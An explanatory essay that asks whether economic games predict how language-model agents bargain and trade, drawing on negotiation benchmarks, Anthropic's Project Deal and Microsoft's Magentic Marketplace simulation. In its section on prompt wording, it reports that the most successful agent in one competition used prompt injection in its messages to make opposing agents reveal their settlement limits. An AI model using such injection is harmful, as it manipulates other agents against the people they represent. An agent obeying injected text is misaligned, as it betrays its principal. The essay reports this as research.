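# Do games predict how language-model agents trade, compete and share in marketplaces and field experiments?

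## What the games measure and what they could predict about a market

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools and messages to pursue a goal over many steps. It might search a catalogue, write to a seller, read the reply, make a counter-offer and pay. The person or firm it acts for is called its principal.

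Economists have long studied cooperation between people with stylized games, which are short tasks with fixed moves and stated payoffs. In the last few years, researchers have run language models through the same games cheaply and many times. Language models have also begun to haggle, set prices and share budgets with one another in simulated markets and in a few trials with real goods and money. Using the games to predict behavior in these markets would be useful because a game takes minutes to run, while a market trial can take weeks and put someone's money at risk.

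### How a model plays a game

A researcher writes the rules and payoffs into a prompt (the text a model receives), asks for a move, and uses a script to extract the move from the answer. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researcher runs it many times and calculates the share of cooperative answers, called the cooperation rate. Brookins and DeBacker (2024) used this method in *Playing games with GPT*, with Python scripts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A game of several rounds needs a longer prompt. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes tournaments in which researchers from King's College London and Oxford collected more than 30,000 decisions. In every round, they gave each model the full history of play, the payoffs and the probability that the game would end. A model tested this way is barely an agent, because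 it has no tools and nothing to look up.

In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the most studied of these games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the table below, player A's points come first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection pays A one point more either way, and B faces the same sums. Mutual defection is therefore the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet both players would prefer 2 points to 1. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto optimum: nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. (So is the cell where A takes 3 and B gets nothing, because any change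 that helps B costs A. A Pareto optimum need not be fair.)

The public goods game extends this to a group. The economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, write the payoff of player i as

P_i = e − g_i + β × (sum of all contributions)

where e is the money each player starts with, g_i is what player i puts into the common fund, and β is what each player gets back per unit in the fund. The dilemma needs β below 1 and β times the number of players above 1. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, ran a version with four players and £10 each, doubling the fund and splitting it equally, which makes β one half. If all four give everything, each ends with 10 − 10 + 0.5 × 40 = £20. If nobody gives, each keeps £10. A single holdout among three full contributors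 walks away with 10 + 0.5 × 30 = £25 and leaves the others £15. Every pound given returns only 50p to the giver, so the Nash equilibrium is for all to give nothing, although all four would be better off if all gave. Real players did not settle there: 21% gave nothing, 21% gave the full £10, and the rest fell in between.

Both games are social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if everyone does. Researchers often average a model's behaviour across several such games and treat the result as the model's cooperative profile.

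### The ladder from game to shop

Between a payoff table and a shop with customers lie several steps, and each adds something that the game left out.

| Setting | What is at stake | What the setting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Points in a prompt | Nothing yet: fixed moves, stated payoffs, no choice of partner |
| Simulated market | Invented goods and money | Search, free text, memory, partners one can choose |
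| Field experiment | Real goods, money or customers | A principal who gains or loses by the result |
| Running business | A real till, for weeks or months | No script, no fixed end, mistakes that pile up |

The Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing vending businesses, is a simulated market. An agent marketplace, where agents act for both buyers and sellers, is also a simulated market if its goods exist only in software. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded real belongings for their owners, is a field experiment, meaning a controlled trial in a real setting.

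Any of these additions could make the game a worse predictor of behavior in a market. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer never reaches a fairer seller further down the list, however much it values fairness. Free text lets agents make promises, flatter and lie. Memory lets an agent retaliate against a partner that treated it badly, if it still has the record. A cheated player can leave a market, unlike a matrix game, so a model that exploits others may run out of trading partners. The principal probably matters most, because a model that gives away half the pot in a game gives away points that nobody owns, while an equally generous agent in a market gives away someone's money.

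Making a game even slightly more complex can make its scores harder to interpret. *GLEE* (2024) uses bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games in which players talk in free text. It found that no single model did best on both efficiency and fairness against every opponent, and that results depended a good deal on which models were paired. People's results also depended on their role, and in bargaining they did better than the models on one side and considerably worse on the other.

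Moving from a game to a more realistic setting usually changes several things at once, so a failed prediction does not show which change caused the failure. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tested people in smaller steps. Participants played the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum and the other takes what is left, and a few days later a charity collector approached them on a university square. Giving in the standard game had a correlation of 0.21 with giving on the square (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). Replacing the other player with a charity did not help. Having participants earn the money first raised the correlation by 0.40, and adding a collector with a bucket at the laboratory door took it to 0.65. Making the game more like the collection on the square therefore improved predictions of giving there, but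 none of the changes improved predictions of who would look into volunteering.

### Three ways for a game to be right

A game can predict a market in more than one sense. In the invented example below, three models play a game and then trade in a market, where cooperating means delivering what they promised. The game and the market each have a second version in which the models can see one another's past ratings.

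| Model | Game | Market | Game with ratings | Market with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 90% | 58% |
| B | 60% | 35% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 55% | 24% |

A level match means that the amount of cooperation is the same in the game and the market. The levels don't match here, because the market rates without ratings are 20 to 30 points below the game rates. A rank match means that the order of the models is the same, and here it is A, B, C in both settings. A direction match means that a treatment has an effect of the same sign in both settings. The direction matches here too, because ratings raise cooperation in both. If the market rates for A, B and C had instead been 40%, 60% and 80%, the average would have matched the game exactly, but the order would have been reversed.

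Which sense matters depends on what the prediction is for. Someone choosing a model to shop for them needs the rank. A marketplace designer deciding whether to show ratings needs only the direction of the effect. A regulator who wants to know how much cheating to expect needs the level, which is the hardest to predict, partly because it requires a common scale for the game and the market. For example, a cooperation rate of 65% in a game has no obvious equivalent in pounds saved by buyers. Rank and direction are easier to test, but also easier to get right by luck. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess is right one time in six, and a coin toss gets the sign of a single effect right half the time.

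All of this supposes a paired comparison, with the same model version measured in both the game and the richer setting. Few studies include one, though one study covers 41 models in games and team tasks. More often, one group has tested a model in a game and another group, a year or two later, has watched a different model trade. If both models look generous, that is weak evidence, because the model, the prompt and the payoffs all changed together, and any of them could have produced the agreement or hidden it. Even studies that list the same model name may have tested different versions. Brookins and DeBacker warn that OpenAI kept updating the model behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo. A paired comparison rules out a change of model as an explanation, but not a change of prompt, since researchers normally have to rewrite the prompt when they change the setting.

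### Equilibrium and a model's own record

People who say that "game theory predicts" something about agents may mean either of two forecasts. The first comes from equilibrium theory, which works from the payoffs alone, assumes that players pursue them without error, and needs no data on any model. It predicts no cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The second assumes that a model will behave in a market as it did in tests. It predicts that a model that cooperated in two thirds of its games will be a fairly cooperative trader.

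Game scores and equilibrium theory can give conflicting forecasts, and a market trial can then show which was more accurate. If agents that cooperated in the games undercut each other in the market until nobody earns anything, equilibrium theory may have predicted well and the game scores poorly. But when a model defects in every game and then in the market, both forecasts were right, so the trial doesn't show which is the better predictor.

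When a game repeats, it can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that each round of the prisoner's dilemma above is followed by another with probability p, and that both players cooperate until one defects and then defect for good. Steady cooperation earns each player 2/(1 − p) points on average. A player who defects now gets 3 points and then 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation is at least as good whenever p is one half or more, so both cooperation and permanent defection are then equilibria. Traders in a market tend to meet again, so equilibrium theory alone often does not settle which outcome to expect, but a model's habits might. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) reports that after a single defection by the other player, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. That habit can help sustain an agreement, but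 it also means that one misread message could end it.

### What models have done in games so far

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare language models with people in strategic games. Teo concluded that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. The review is a preprint by one independent researcher who took the sizes of most effects from abstracts, and two of the fifteen studies had no human participants. A bigger problem is that the conclusion would fit almost any result, since "more cooperative" and "closer to the Nash equilibrium" are opposites in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

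Teo also proposes that models retrieve the textbook solution in well-known games, while people work out a rough version of it and get it wrong. The review's best figure is evidence against this explanation. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did, about 65% of the time compared with 37%.

Both numbers come from Brookins and DeBacker, who ran the model in June 2023, and it is now a very old model. The human figure also means little without the game's payoffs. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), people played four versions of the game that differed only in the reward for mutual cooperation, and cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that reward increased.

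Models from 2024 looked even more cooperative. Xie et al. (2024) tested the flagship models of five companies and found cooperation rates between 60% and 100%, against about 45% for people. Three of the five cooperated in every run, so the game cannot rank those three for comparison with a market ranking. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game, though the models differed considerably from one another.

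Some of the evidence points the other way. Among the studies in Teo's table, one by Kitadai and colleagues found that stronger reasoning moved ultimatum bargaining towards the theoretical solution and away from human behaviour, and one by Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 was more cooperative than people but Llama 3 was less. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) claims in its title that models reproduce human play. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared the spread of answers in seven games, using recent systems. General-purpose models, including Google's Gemini Argon, were further from the human spread than models built to imitate human decisions, by 1 to 20 percent of the possible range. Those distances have no sign, so they do not show whether the newer models were kinder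 or harsher than people.

If the older game results carried over directly to markets, bargaining agents would divide the surplus fairly evenly. Surplus is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. If those are £50 and £30, the surplus is £20, and a price of £40 splits it in half. Rival sellers would also find it easy to reach a truce, an agreement to stop undercutting each other. A truce is cooperation in the game-theoretic sense, but it lowers consumer welfare (the sum over buyers of the value received minus the price paid). A high cooperation score is therefore not necessarily a good sign for a marketplace.

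### People in the laboratory and outside it

Economists have already debated whether laboratory games predict how people behave elsewhere. Levitt and List gave five reasons why behaviour might not carry over: moral considerations, the experimenter's scrutiny, the context of the decision, the kind of person who volunteers, and the size of the stakes. Their most telling example is List's experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who did not know that anyone was studying them. There, the link between price and quality nearly vanished, except where a buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

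Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had 363 people play seven games. On another day, as the players left the laboratory, a stranger asked them for help with boxes, the loan of a phone or a donation. Choices in one game often correlated with choices in another, which suggests something like a cooperative profile, but the games hardly predicted how people treated the stranger. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that one of forty correlations between games and field behaviour was statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two, and none survived correction for multiple tests. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, so the study could have missed weak links. Across the wider literature, the two economists found an average correlation of 0.14, as Wang and Navarro-Martinez report. Other studies have found a link. Fehr and Leibbrandt's *A field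 study on cooperativeness and impatience* (2011) examined fishermen who share open-access waters, where each catch leaves less for everybody. Those who cooperated more in a public goods game also exploited the fishing grounds less in their daily work. The game and the job posed much the same problem, since in both a person gives something up to benefit the others.

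## Bargaining between two agents: negotiation games and Anthropic's Project Deal

Bargaining over a single price is about the simplest trade two agents can make. Negotiation games suggest that a stronger model gets a better price for the person it represents, and that the person's instructions also matter, though the studies differ on how much. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market where agents traded belongings for the company's employees. Some employees had a stronger model than others, and some asked their agents to bargain much harder, so we can roughly check both claims against the results.

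### Measuring who got the better deal

A reservation price is the point beyond which a trader would rather walk away: the buyer's maximum or the seller's minimum. The price divides the surplus between them:

seller's share = (price − seller's minimum) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

Suppose a seller will take no less than £60 for a desk and a buyer will pay no more than £100. These limits are their reservation prices. At a price of £90, the seller gets (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 75%, of the gap between the limits, and the buyer gets the other 25%. If the seller's minimum were £80 instead, the same £90 would give each side half. We therefore can't tell who bargained well from a price or a discount unless we also know both reservation prices.

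Failed deals count too, because both sides get nothing from them. A seller that takes 75% of the surplus but closes only half its deals averages 37.5%, less than the 50% it would average by closing every deal at an even split.

As in repeated games, equilibrium theory does not predict a single outcome. If each side names one price and they trade only when the two match, every price from £60 to £100 is a Nash equilibrium, because either side would lose the deal by changing its price alone.

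### Stronger models against weaker ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over 50 products sampled from a set of 100 vehicles, electronic devices and properties. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost (estimated by GPT-4o), and only the buyer saw its budget. The buyer went first, and the two took turns for up to 30 rounds while GPT-4o extracted the latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Qwen family played both roles against every model, including themselves. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and at that lowest budget the right move was to refuse the deal.

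OpenAI's o3 did best overall, getting the largest discounts as a buyer and making the smallest concessions as a seller. GPT-3.5 did worst. Zhu and colleagues matched weaker models against a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, to measure how much money such gaps in performance cost.

| Model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount from retail when it bought | Discount from retail when it sold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 6.11% | 6.11% |
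| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.08% | 11.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.14% | 13.09% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.99% | 17.35% |

In dollar terms, the weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1, and the weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These figures cover only 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal. The average payment was more than $1.2 million, so houses dominate the figures. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their table compares sale prices. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, because the seller's costs don't fall with the price.

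The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer moved the discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Among six Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the larger ones got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

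GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on the deals it closed, but it closed too few to make a good total profit. GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5 by combining decent margins with a decent number of sales. Weaker models also broke the rules set by the people they represented. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases, and several weaker buyers paid more than the retail price when their budgets allowed it. Often, the buyer had disclosed its budget when the seller asked, although its prompt told it not to unless necessary.

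Benchmarks of newer models also show large gaps between them. *AgenticPay* (2026) tested five models on more than 110 negotiation tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two models in Project Deal, had the highest overall score. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run an online business for a simulated year and bargain with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Accepting the supplier's first quote scores 50% on this scale. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so the models differed in how good their deals were.

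But a stronger model doesn't always take more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tripled the margin from 30 to 90 in a game between firms in a supply chain. With the larger margin, GPT-4o-mini earned significantly more as a buyer than GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, because GPT-5.2 left more of the surplus to the seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that o3, the best negotiator in Zhu's tests, took close to half of the surplus as a buyer (44% to 50%), whether it could afford a high price or only a low one. Strong models may do well in these games mainly by avoiding bad deals, rather than by pushing the other side for a larger share.

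The same model also tends to do better as a seller than as a buyer. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 models took a larger share of the surplus when selling than when buying, although they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers. The models bargained against a fixed program rather than a second language model, so a weak opponent in one role can't explain the difference between models.

### One model with different instructions

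*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of instructions by running every prompt on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, which made about 120,000 negotiations. (The published version counts more than 180,000, according to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.) The results have a practical use, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already have AI agents negotiating with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026).

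GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less value in the deals they reached. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less value in total. These are correlations across prompts, so they could partly reflect other habits of people who write warm or dominant prompts. The comparisons of value claimed also exclude failed talks, which were less common for warm agents.

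Some prompts used tactics that would be useless against people. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping text into its messages that the other model treated as instructions, to make opponents reveal what they would settle for. Those opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The best all-round prompt told its agent to prepare at length before making any offer. That agent closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Every agent ran on the same model, so the results show that wording alone can change outcomes substantially, but not how its effect compares with that of a better model.

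*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two agents had a surplus of $4,000 to split. At a price of $20,500, the seller's share would be 62.5%. Each person's bonus was the average surplus their two agents won, divided by 1,000, so a person whose agents each won $2,000 earned $2. People could run as many trial negotiations as they wanted before submitting their playbooks.

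Everyone had the same goal, but the results varied widely, with clusters at no deal and at an even split. People's measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation, while embeddings (numerical summaries of the prompts' text) explained 63%. According to one slide, better models made "not much of a difference" to the results. Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas that January, also reports in the notes that changing the model did not substantially change the outcome, and that the gender gap among people bargaining directly reversed when their agents bargained for them.

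So the games do not give one clear forecast. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the choice of model should matter a good deal, while those from Imas and colleagues suggest that it should matter little and the prompt should matter a lot. The difference may come from how much of the strategy the prompts left to the model. Zhu and colleagues gave every buyer the same brief instructions, so the model had to supply the strategy. A detailed playbook already contains one, which a weaker model may be able to carry out.

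### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. It paid this out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any messages. One employee wanted to seem nice because the other traders were coworkers. Another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". A third asked the agent to act like an exasperated cowboy, which it did.

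The market ran in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agents took turns in random order, and each could use its turn to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, with no set bargaining procedure, and could not check with their owners. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time.

| Run | Models | Could employees watch? | Did the goods change hands? |
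|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opus 4.5 for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Opus 4.5 for everyone | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In runs B and C, each participant had an equal chance of getting either model. Participants learned which run was real only after answering a survey about all four.

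In run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The owners then met and handed over the goods, including 19 ping-pong balls and a snowboard whose buyer already owned an identical one. In the survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for such a service.

This makes Project Deal a field experiment with an important limitation. Run A involved real exchanges, but everyone in it had the same model. The random comparison between Opus and Haiku comes from two other runs, in which the items and owners were real but the sales were not. The owners did not know this when they gave their instructions, so the instructions should be as serious as in a real sale. But the trial has not yet shown what happens when a Haiku user has to hand over the item.

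### What the stronger model was worth

A simple average of prices would be misleading, because Opus agents might happen to have sold dearer things. Anthropic therefore used a regression with fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each item and each run. In outline:

price = item baseline + run baseline + a × (Opus seller) + b × (Opus buyer) + error

Each bracket is 1 if that side had Opus and 0 if it had Haiku. The item baseline absorbs everything that stays the same about an item, such as its quality, so the regression compares a bicycle with the same bicycle in another run. The run baseline absorbs anything that raised prices throughout one market. After accounting for both baselines, a and b are the average differences in price associated with having Opus on each side.

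A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Anthropic picked this example because it was striking. Across all 782 completed trades, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item (p = 0.030) and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less (p = 0.015). The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the model made no difference. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, and the seller and buyer effects were about 13% and 12% of the mean.

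Anthropic also compared the prices of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). This check is simpler but doesn't account for the buyer, which may be why its figure is a little higher.

Opus users also made 2.07 more deals (p = 0.001). Anthropic used a baseline for each person, so this estimate compares people's results under Opus with their own results under Haiku. The difference is large, since the average person made between five and six deals per run, counting both sales and purchases. But the two kinds of agent were competing for the same goods and buyers, so some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users, and the figure doesn't mean that everyone would make two more deals if everyone switched to Opus. The evidence was weaker for sales alone, where an item was 6.63 percentage points more likely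 to sell with Opus (p = 0.057).

Opus sellers got a raw average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the regression's $2.45 estimate for the effect of the buyer's model. Part of it may come from more expensive items, because the raw averages don't adjust for what was sold. Or Opus sellers may have done especially well against Haiku buyers, which the regression wouldn't show because it estimates one average effect for each side and adds them together.

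Another weakness of the price estimates is that they include only completed deals, and the agents chose which deals to make. If an Opus seller found someone who badly wanted a lamp and got $30, while a Haiku seller took $20 from the first buyer who replied, the regression would attribute the $10 difference to Opus even if it haggled no better. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this could make the effect look too big. The extra $10 is still a real benefit to the lamp's owner, but it makes the comparison with the games harder, because in most of them an agent has one opponent and cannot look for a better one.

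Failed deals can also cause selection bias. If Opus had sold only when it could get a high price, its average sale price would look good even though many of its items went unsold. That probably didn't happen here, because items with Opus sellers were, if anything, more likely to sell.

### The disadvantage that people didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Opus users were 0.217 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

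Anthropic also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one (p = 0.345). In a group this small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for significance at the 5% level, so a moderate preference could go undetected. An average fairness rating near 4 can also result from complaints in opposite directions cancelling out.

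Still, it is plausible that people didn't notice. A $2.50 difference is small in absolute terms, and someone who gets the book they wanted may not care about it. The participants saw the results of all four runs side by side, whereas a normal customer who sends an agent shopping sees one price and has no way of knowing what a better agent would have paid.

The games could not have predicted how owners would react, because nobody owned the goods, but they suggest why the problem might be hard to see. In Zhu's tests, a weak buyer overpaid by only about 2%, which few people would spot on a single purchase. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who use small models on their own devices to deal with merchants who use large ones. These consumers would lose a little on each purchase, and the losses would add up. Project Deal makes that concern more credible, although its traders were colleagues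 with a free $100, not customers dealing with a company.

### Whether aggressive instructions helped

Claude read the interviews and classified each person as having asked for aggressive bargaining or not. Anthropic then compared the two groups.

| Outcome for aggressive traders | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Sale price, after allowing for the asking price | about +$0.95 | 0.275 |
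| Price paid when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant. Based on the MIT competition, aggressive agents should have made fewer deals but got better prices. The estimates instead suggest that aggressive sellers made slightly more sales and aggressive buyers paid slightly higher prices, but they are too imprecise to count as evidence that the forecast was wrong.

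The estimates are imprecise. For buyers, an estimate of $0.56 with a p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to +$4.50. The data are therefore compatible with aggressive buyers saving $3 per item, more than the saving from having Opus. Anthropic's conclusion that model quality "mattered much more" than instructions is too strong, because finding one effect significant and the other not doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

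The seller result also depends on what counts as an instruction. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher. Those asking prices came from the interviews, so they were part of what people told their agents to do. The adjustment is right if aggressive people simply had more valuable things to sell, but if a high asking price is a bargaining tactic, adjusting for it removes some of the effect Anthropic was trying to measure. Anthropic didn't assign asking prices or bargaining styles at random, so the trial can't separate these two explanations.

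### Which forecasts held up

The forecast that a stronger model gets better prices was right in direction for both buyers and sellers. Anthropic notes that Project Deal's results resemble those of Zhu and colleagues. The results fit less well with the report by Imas and colleagues that better models made little difference, and a reader of that study alone would have expected the wrong result.

The games were less accurate about which side benefits more from a better model. Zhu and colleagues found that the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, but in Project Deal the two effects were almost equal, at $2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers. The difference in rules may explain this. In Zhu's games, the buyer always made the first offer, had only one seller to deal with and did not know the seller's cost. In Project Deal, either side could make the first offer, and agents could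 trade with someone else instead. A better model may help a buyer more when there are several possible sellers.

The level cannot be tested well, because Zhu measured discounts from retail prices on new goods, while Anthropic measured dollars on used ones. The seller effect, at 13% of the mean price, happens to be within the 7% to 14% that weak sellers lost in Zhu's tests. But the surplus on a second-hand lamp can be a much larger part of its price than the surplus on a house, so the same percentage of price could be a very different share of the surplus. The main results of Project Deal do not give each model's average share of the surplus.

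This comparison is also unpaired. Zhu and colleagues tested no Claude models, the MIT competition used only GPT-4o-mini, and AgenticPay tested Opus 4.5 but not Haiku 4.5. The agreement is between separate studies that each compared a stronger model with a weaker one. It supports the general claim that capability helps in bargaining, but it doesn't show that a game score for Opus or Haiku would have predicted the $2.68.

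The forecast about instructions did not clearly hold. In another footnote, Anthropic says its result is "somewhat in tension" with Imas and colleagues. This may be because there were few traders, or because participants had little reason to bargain hard over items with a median price of $12. Anthropic also says it did not make the market especially competitive. An instruction to be ruthless may matter more between companies trying to profit from each other.

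The instructions also differed greatly between the two studies. Imas and colleagues paid people for their results and let them test and rewrite a full playbook. Anthropic's volunteers mentioned their preferences in a short interview, and the analysis classified these only as aggressive or not. That label leaves out most of what a playbook contains, such as when to concede and what to do if the other side won't move. Imas's 63% describes the prompts as a whole, so the effect of aggression alone could be small in both studies.

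The agents may also not have followed the instruction to be aggressive. Anthropic thinks they generally did as they were told, and cites the agent that talked like a cowboy at its owner's request. But an agent can adopt the style its owner asked for and still bargain badly. The cowboy agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bicycle before anyone had offered one, which is much the same mistake that Zhu's weaker buyers made. Comparing the opening offers and concessions of aggressive and friendly agents would show whether the instructions changed how they bargained.

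A better test would assign both the model and the instructions at random, with some agents getting a one-line request and others a full playbook. If playbooks can replace some of a model's skill, the gap between Opus and Haiku should shrink when both have one. A smaller gap would explain why Imas and colleagues found little difference between models while Zhu and Anthropic found a clear one. If the gap stayed the same, the disagreement would have to come from something else, such as which models the studies compared.

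## Choosing among many sellers: the Magentic Marketplace simulation

Opus may have gained part of its advantage in Project Deal by finding better trading partners, a skill most negotiation games don't test. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a marketplace of agents where the main task is finding the right seller. The customers, restaurants and contractors are all invented, and the Microsoft team released the code so that others can run it.

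### How a purchase works

Each customer has a buyer agent and each business has a seller agent. A central server lists the businesses, passes on messages and records payments. A purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer agent receives a request in ordinary language for one to three items and one or two features, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating.
2. It searches the market and gets back names and short descriptions of businesses.
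3. It writes to some of them to ask about prices and features.
4. The seller agents answer in text or send an order proposal, which lists items, quantities and prices.
5. The buyer agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

Only buyers can search, so a business has to wait for a buyer to write first. The small market has 33 buyers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 and 300. The researchers generated businesses to suit each buyer's order, but gave only some of them all the features the buyer wanted. They also varied prices at random, so two equally suitable restaurants could charge different amounts for the same dish.

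Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three smaller ones that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B. All date from 2024 or 2025.

### What a purchase is worth

The customer's gain from a purchase, or utility, is

U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer in dollars, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and feature requested and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays the average price therefore gains as much as the restaurant takes in. Adding up U over all purchases gives the consumer welfare.

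One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the plate costs $10.99 on average, V is $21.98. The other prices below are invented.

| Purchase | F | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, both features | 1 | $10.99 | $10.99 |
| Cheaper, both features | 1 | $9.50 | $12.48 |
| Cheapest, no live music | 0 | $8.00 | −$8.00 |
| No purchase | – | – | $0 |

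The $8 meal is the cheapest, but buying it leaves the customer worse off than buying nothing. Under this formula, negotiating 10% off the average price would save the customer $1.10, while a missing feature loses them $21.98 of value, so finding a suitable seller matters about 20 times as much as getting that discount.

The all-or-nothing rule is strict, since most people would still get some value from a good meal without a band. If a missing feature removed only part of the value, search mistakes would do less damage and bargaining would matter more. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the same experiments, describes this setup as a starting point and invites researchers to try more nuanced measures.

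### Perfect search and ordinary search

The researchers compared the agents with four simple rules for choosing a business. Each rule considers every business that sells the requested items.

| Baseline | What it takes into account | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Random, right items | Items only | At random |
| Cheapest, right items | Items and prices | Lowest price |
| Random, right items and features | Items and features | At random among suitable businesses |
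| Optimal | Items, features and prices | Lowest price among suitable businesses |

The agents shopped under two conditions. With perfect search, they received the three businesses that best matched the request. With lexical search, which matches the words in a query to the menus, they wrote their own queries and got results in pages of ten.

With lexical search, all the paid models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat the first two baselines. The second baseline has every price in the market but no information about features, so these agents gained more from asking about features than they would have from a complete price list.

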